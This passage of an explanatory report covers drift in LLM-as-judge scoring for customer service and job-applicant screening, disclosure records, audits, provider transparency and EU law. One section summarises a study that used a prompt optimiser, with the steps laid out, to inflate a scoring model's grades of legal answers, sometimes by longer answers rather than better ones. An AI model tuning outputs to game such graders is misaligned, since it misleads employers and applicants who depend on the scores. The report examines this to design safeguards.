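Other methods were steadier. With Gemma 4 on the Low–First streams, searching for good scored examples kept the median error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout. Kleinkop and colleagues tested twelve combinations of scoring model and optimiser in this part of the study. All twelve lost some of their advantage over the untuned prompt straight after the shift, but were again doing better than it by the end of the streams.

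PromptOps can also run an optimiser in response to errors. One version did this whenever the average error on the last 20 human-scored items reached 0.4 points, then started counting again. On the Low–First streams, this cut the rubric optimiser's overall error from 0.53 under the fixed schedule to 0.47, and the error for GEPA, the more general prompt optimiser, from 0.59 to 0.49. A slower trigger, which waited for an average error of 0.6 over 50 items, gave the rubric optimiser an error of 0.56, slightly worse than the fixed schedule.

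It isn't clear how much of the gain came from detecting the shift. The fast trigger could run the optimiser up to 25 times in 500 items, compared with six on the schedule. Its limit of 0.4 was also close to the rubric optimiser's error of 0.37 before the shift, so chance alone would probably have triggered it often. A schedule with as many runs as the trigger would have been a fairer comparison. The trigger results are medians from only three streams.

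The experiment gave PromptOps unusually good information. A human score arrived immediately after every item, and the system treated it as correct. With 300 human scores a week, the company would wait about half a day for the latest 20, plus the time reviewers took to score them, and some of those scores would be wrong. The scoring model never changed during the experiment, so the results apply to new kinds of item and don't show how well the same methods would correct the scores after a silent model update.

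### Quick recalibration or stable scores

The case for acting quickly is that errors accumulate while the company waits. Suppose the company scores 10,000 replies a week, 14% of them bad, and the share of bad replies that the model catches falls from 70% to 50%. Each week of delay lets an additional 280 bad replies through unread.

But frequent edits can fit the prompt too closely to recent replies, as the Split streams showed. They can also stop the reference set from being an independent test. If the company keeps the edits that do best on the same 300 replies, the prompt gradually becomes fitted to them, even though none appears in it. The company should use a separate set to choose edits and replace part of the reference set from time to time.

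Every edit can also create a false trend. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two identical groups of essays in Sunkavalli's study would make the second group appear to have done 133 points worse. Sunkavalli corrected each model's average using 100 human-scored essays, which reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average. Any single correction would usually be accurate to within about 13 points. Because each version's correction uses human scores instead of the previous version's, the errors don't build up from one edit to the next, but the model has to rescore the human-scored items after every edit.

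Stability matters most for reports that compare one month with another, and speed matters most for deciding which replies people read, so the company can treat the two uses separately. If the scoring model suddenly becomes more lenient, the company can raise the threshold the same day, so that more replies go to people, and leave the prompt unchanged until it understands the cause. If its own edit caused the problem, it can restore the previous version. Both steps are easy to reverse, and neither requires a new prompt based on 20 recent errors.

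A new prompt should go through a slower process. At Netflix, an alert would start the retuning automatically, but a person has to approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the old one remains available. No alert fired during the five-week test, so Netflix has not yet used this process on live traffic.

Before approving a new prompt, the company should test it on two sets of human-scored replies that were not used to write it. One set should contain recent replies, because testing only on old ones could lead the company to reject a change it needs. The other should contain older kinds of reply that customers still receive, to check whether the new prompt does worse on anything the old one did well. If agreement is falling gradually, it will often be worth waiting two or three weeks to collect enough human scores.

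## Monitoring and disclosure when the calibration is secret

The customer-service company can investigate a change in its scores because it wrote the scoring prompt and has the human scores. A client who buys scores from another firm usually doesn't have the prompt or the human scores.

Suppose a screening firm, the operator, uses a hosted model to score job applicants' written answers. The firm sends its client, an employer, a score for each applicant and a recommendation to interview or reject. It keeps its scoring prompt, examples, score mapping and threshold secret.

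| Party | What it can see | Drift it can detect | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The weights, the serving system and the text of each request | Its own updates and many of its own faults | Whether the scores still match the firm's reviewers |
| Screening firm | Its whole calibration, the raw scores and its human scores | Its own edits, a change in reference-set results and, with new human scores, trouble with new kinds of answer | What the provider changed |
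| Employer | Final scores and recommendations | A change in the average score or the share recommended | Whether the applicants, the prompt or the model changed |
| Applicant | One decision, perhaps with a score or reasons | Almost none | Whether the same answer would have passed last month |

The provider can see part of the calibration, because the firm sends its scoring prompt and examples with every request. The firm applies the mapping and threshold afterwards on its own computers, so the provider never receives those. An applicant knows least, and comparing results with a few friends would hardly help, because they all gave different answers.

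### The case for secrecy

Reviewers may spend hundreds of hours producing a bank of human-scored examples, which a competitor could copy in minutes if the firm published it. The examples may also contain real applicants' answers, which the firm may have no right to publish.

Secrecy also makes scores harder to game. If the prompt gives an extra point for a measurable achievement, an applicant who reads it can invent one. Scores would rise without the applicants being any better, which would hurt both the employer and the firm.

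Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, measured how far scores rise when somebody tunes answers to a scoring model. Four language models answered open questions from Swiss law exams, and a scoring model graded the answers on a scale equivalent to 0–100. An optimiser then rewrote each answering model's instructions over six rounds:

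1. The answering model wrote four answers to each of 60 questions, and the scoring model graded them.
2. The optimiser took the answers that scored below the original instructions' results, described what was wrong with them and rewrote the instructions.
3. The answering model tried the new instructions on 240 other questions. The instructions with the best average score went into the next round.

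Scores from the same scoring model rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points on 2,541 questions that the optimiser hadn't used. Elganayni and colleagues then had a different scoring model grade the answers. Qwen3-32B was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3.

| Answering model | Tuned on Qwen, scored by Qwen | Tuned on Qwen, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned on DeepSeek, scored by Qwen |
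|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +7.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.9 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +12.1 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

The gains carried over in all eight tests. For three of the four answering models, instructions tuned on Qwen, which grades leniently, got higher scores from DeepSeek than instructions tuned on DeepSeek itself. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. DeepSeek's criticisms led to narrow rules, such as one about the tax treatment of general partnerships, while Qwen's led to general outlines that suited many questions.

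Gains that carry over from one scoring model to the other may still come from gaming. The two models may share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, or the answers may really have improved. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. The revised answers were also all longer, and the scoring models didn't mark them down for wordiness even when they commented on it. Ten questions chosen for their large gains are weak evidence about the other 2,531, so we can't tell from the study how much of the average gain a law professor would have awarded.

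The study also gives only limited support to keeping the prompt secret. Each run of the optimiser needed at least 7,200 graded answers to learn from. An applicant who submits one answer can't do this, but a coaching company could practise on an open-weight model and hope that the gains carry over to the firm's model. Both scoring models in the study used the same scoring prompt, so nobody knows how much of the gain would have survived a different, secret prompt. The firm should in any case limit repeat submissions and detailed feedback, since an optimiser can use both without seeing the prompt.

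Using several scoring models may also help. When the optimiser tried to raise the lowest score from a panel of three, the panel's scores rose by only 0.8 points. Elganayni and colleagues tested this with only one answering model, and suggest that conflicting criticisms from the panel held the optimiser back.

### The case for disclosure

In March, the screening firm recommends 300 of the employer's 1,000 applicants. In September, it recommends 400 of another 1,000. The employer ran a recruitment campaign over the summer and gives it the credit. But the firm also loosened its scoring prompt in July. The employer knows only the total on the left of this equation:

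change in share recommended = effect of different applicants + effect of different scoring

If scores rise by 10 points, the employer can't tell whether the applicants improved or the calibration changed. The applicants may even have got worse by 5 points while the calibration added 15. The employer might then repeat an expensive recruiting campaign that achieved nothing. It could eventually check how well the people it hired do their jobs, but that takes months and excludes everyone it rejected.

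The firm also has a reason to prefer looser scoring, because clients are likely to be pleased when more candidates look promising. Even an honest firm may be slow to question an edit that clients seem to like.

Rejected applicants have a different complaint. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions made by opaque algorithms, and that the organisations using those algorithms may escape adequate scrutiny.

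The employer needs to know when the scoring changed and how the change affected the scores. Publishing the prompt would provide only part of this information. The employer could see which line had changed but couldn't work out the effect by reading it, because equivalent wordings can produce different scores. A published prompt also wouldn't reveal a new threshold or an unannounced update to the model.

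### Records that allow checks without publication

The firm can keep a dated record of every version of its prompt, examples, model, mapping and threshold, with the reason for each edit and its effect on the reference set. Chishti and colleagues recommend storing test results with the prompt version, the model's identifier and the time of the run. They also propose written limits for each kind of risk, with a review whenever an update breaks one. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, advises putting prompts under version control and retesting them whenever the model changes.

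Suppose the firm's reference set contains 300 applications, of which its reviewers would recommend 90. Two entries in the record might look like this:

| | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Live from | 2 March | 14 July |
| Change | New model snapshot | Prompt no longer penalises gaps in employment |
| Reason | Provider retired the old snapshot | Reviewers found that career breaks lowered scores unfairly |
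| Recommended by the model, of 300 | 92 | 118 |
| Also recommended by reviewers | 74 | 80 |

There was a good reason for version 13, but the edit did more than correct an unfair penalty. The model now recommends 6 more of the applicants the reviewers wanted and 20 more of those they didn't. The firm can keep the prompt secret and give the employer only the date, a general description and the two totals. From these, the employer can see that the new scoring raised the share recommended by 8.7 points on identical applications, which explains most of the rise since March.

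The employer still has to trust that the record is genuine. A hash can help with this. It is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a different code. The firm would use it as follows:

1. It puts the prompt, examples, model name, mapping and threshold in one file, with a long random number that stops anyone from guessing the contents by trial and error.
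2. It sends the employer the file's hash on the day the version goes live.
3. If there is a dispute, the firm shows the file to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the employer's copy.

A match proves that the firm hasn't rewritten the file since July, but not that the firm used it to score anyone. To check whether it did, the auditor can rescore a sample of past applications with the recorded version and compare the results with the firm's logs, allowing for the usual variation between runs. The auditor has to do this before the provider retires the model.

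An auditor can also test the service from outside with its own items. In September, it might resubmit 200 randomly chosen applications from March, with the names and other incidental details changed. Suppose the firm recommended 60 of them in March and 78 in September, with 22 changing from reject to interview and 4 from interview to reject. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,900 tests. The estimated effect of the new scoring is 9 points, with a margin of about 5 points either way, so the applicants may also have improved a little.

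To check the scores of new kinds of applicant, the auditor also needs recent answers that independent people have scored. It should keep all its items secret and mix them into ordinary traffic, because a firm that recognised them could tune its prompt to them or return stored scores. The auditor needs a legal basis for using real people's answers.

Giving notice of changes is the least burdensome of these measures. The firm would announce planned edits before they go live, and report any unexplained shift in its reference-set results as soon as it confirms the shift. An employer that receives a notice on 14 July will be less likely in September to credit its summer campaign for a shift in scores.

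### What model providers disclose

The screening firm can record only what it knows about the model, which is mostly what the provider tells it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) assessed how much providers publish about changes to models after release. Their scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations.

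The nine companies that serve their own models averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's percentage score is slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere.

| What the company does | Companies, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
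| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 |
| Documents how customers can request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 |

Most companies publish a good deal about a model at release but much less about later changes. Only three or four of the nine companies (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the dated snapshot used for its measurements. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months.

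The scorecard has four separate questions for companies that host other companies' models, and six of the seven hosts scored 3 out of 4. Only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which shows whether it has compressed the weights. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so customers can check that they are using the same version as before. Both practices show that more disclosure is technically feasible, at least for models whose weights the host holds.

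Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans it explicitly, while the others have broader clauses about competing products. A firm that reruns its own reference set is unlikely to be the target of such clauses, but an auditor who compares several providers and publishes the results takes a greater risk.

The scores measure public documentation, not how often any company changes its models. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked the evidence for each score but didn't score the companies independently, so differences of a point or two mean little.

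Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should create a duty to act:

- If a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, the provider repeats its safety evaluation.
- If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a limit, the provider updates its documentation.
- If the provider changes a component around the model, such as a system prompt, safety classifier or routing rule, it logs the change within a fixed period.

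Under the last rule, Anthropic would have had to log the line that limited Claude Code's answers to 100 words soon after adding it, even though it expected no harm. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical limits only as illustrations and warn that companies could tune their models to any fixed set of prompts. They suggest changing the test prompts regularly or giving private ones to approved outsiders. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or auditing.

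The same rules would suit a screening firm. An edit to its scoring prompt is a change to a component, and the firm can log the edit without deciding whether it matters.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include systems that evaluate job candidates or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives automated ranking of candidates as an example, so the screening firm's system would normally count as high-risk. The customer-service company's system would probably count if it rated human agents' replies to judge their performance, but probably not if it rated only a chatbot's. The Act makes exceptions for some systems that pose no significant risk.

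The Act calls the company that supplies the AI system the "provider", which here is the screening firm, not the company that hosts the model. The employer is the "deployer". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the firm must have a documented plan for monitoring its system. The firm must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

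The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the employer to monitor the system according to the firm's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the firm and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Neither article requires the firm to publish its prompt or to tell the employer about every edit.

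This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including the employer's duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It doesn't list Article 72 among the postponed provisions, but that article seems to have little practical effect yet, because the classification of high-risk systems and the requirements that monitoring must check start only in December 2027.

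Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't specify whether a rewritten scoring prompt or a new underlying model is a significant change in design. A firm that wants to argue that its system's design hasn't changed significantly will need dated records of what it changed.

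Rejected applicants may also have a right to an explanation. As worded in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, the right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant could learn that a low score for written communication led to the rejection, but the wording doesn't mention the scoring prompt or its earlier versions.

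US bank supervisors ask for less when a bank uses a language model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced new guidance on 17 April that replaced the 2011 version. The guidance covers validating and monitoring models, including those that banks buy from vendors, and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. But it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. It also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

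The guidance therefore gives no specific instructions for checking scores that a bank buys from a firm like this one. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that such tools still fall under the general expectations for banks' risk management and governance. The supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI, so this may change.

### An arrangement for both sides

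The screening firm could publish its general criteria, such as clear writing and relevant experience, and keep the exact wording, examples, mapping and threshold secret. Clients would get dated notices, hashes and the effect of each change on the reference set. An auditor bound by confidentiality would see the full record and submit its own test items. Applicants would get the main reasons for their result and could ask a person to review it.

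The European Union's AI Act already provides for confidential inspection in some cases. It lets the Commission's AI Office order access to certain AI systems and appoint independent auditors, and it limits the use of their findings to enforcing the Act. These powers apply mainly where one company, or companies in the same group, built both the model and the system. A screening firm that builds on another company's model would generally answer to national authorities.

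This arrangement would answer the employer's question about September and keep the most easily copied material private. The firm does not yet know whether it could safely publish more, but it can test this. It could run an optimiser against its scoring model once with access to the scoring prompt and once without, then have people grade a random sample of answers from each run. If access to the prompt raises the model's scores by another 7 points and the human scores by about the same amount, publication would mostly help applicants write better answers. If the human scores stay flat, the firm has a good reason for secrecy, but the scoring prompt also needs fixing.

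People will still disagree about how large a change must be before the firm has to tell clients. If it sent a notice for every corrected comma, clients would miss the important ones, but if it alone decides which edits matter, it can leave out an embarrassing one. A reasonable compromise is for the firm to log every edit for the auditor and notify clients when the reference-set result moves by more than an agreed amount. The auditor is harder to keep independent if the firm chooses and pays it, so clients might share the cost and choose the auditor together.

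Applicants have the strongest remaining objection. Notices and audits protect the employer's figures, but an applicant the firm rejected in June under a standard it dropped in July may never find out. The firm could rescore recent rejections after a major edit and tell the employer which results changed. That would take little computing, though the employer may already have filled the job.
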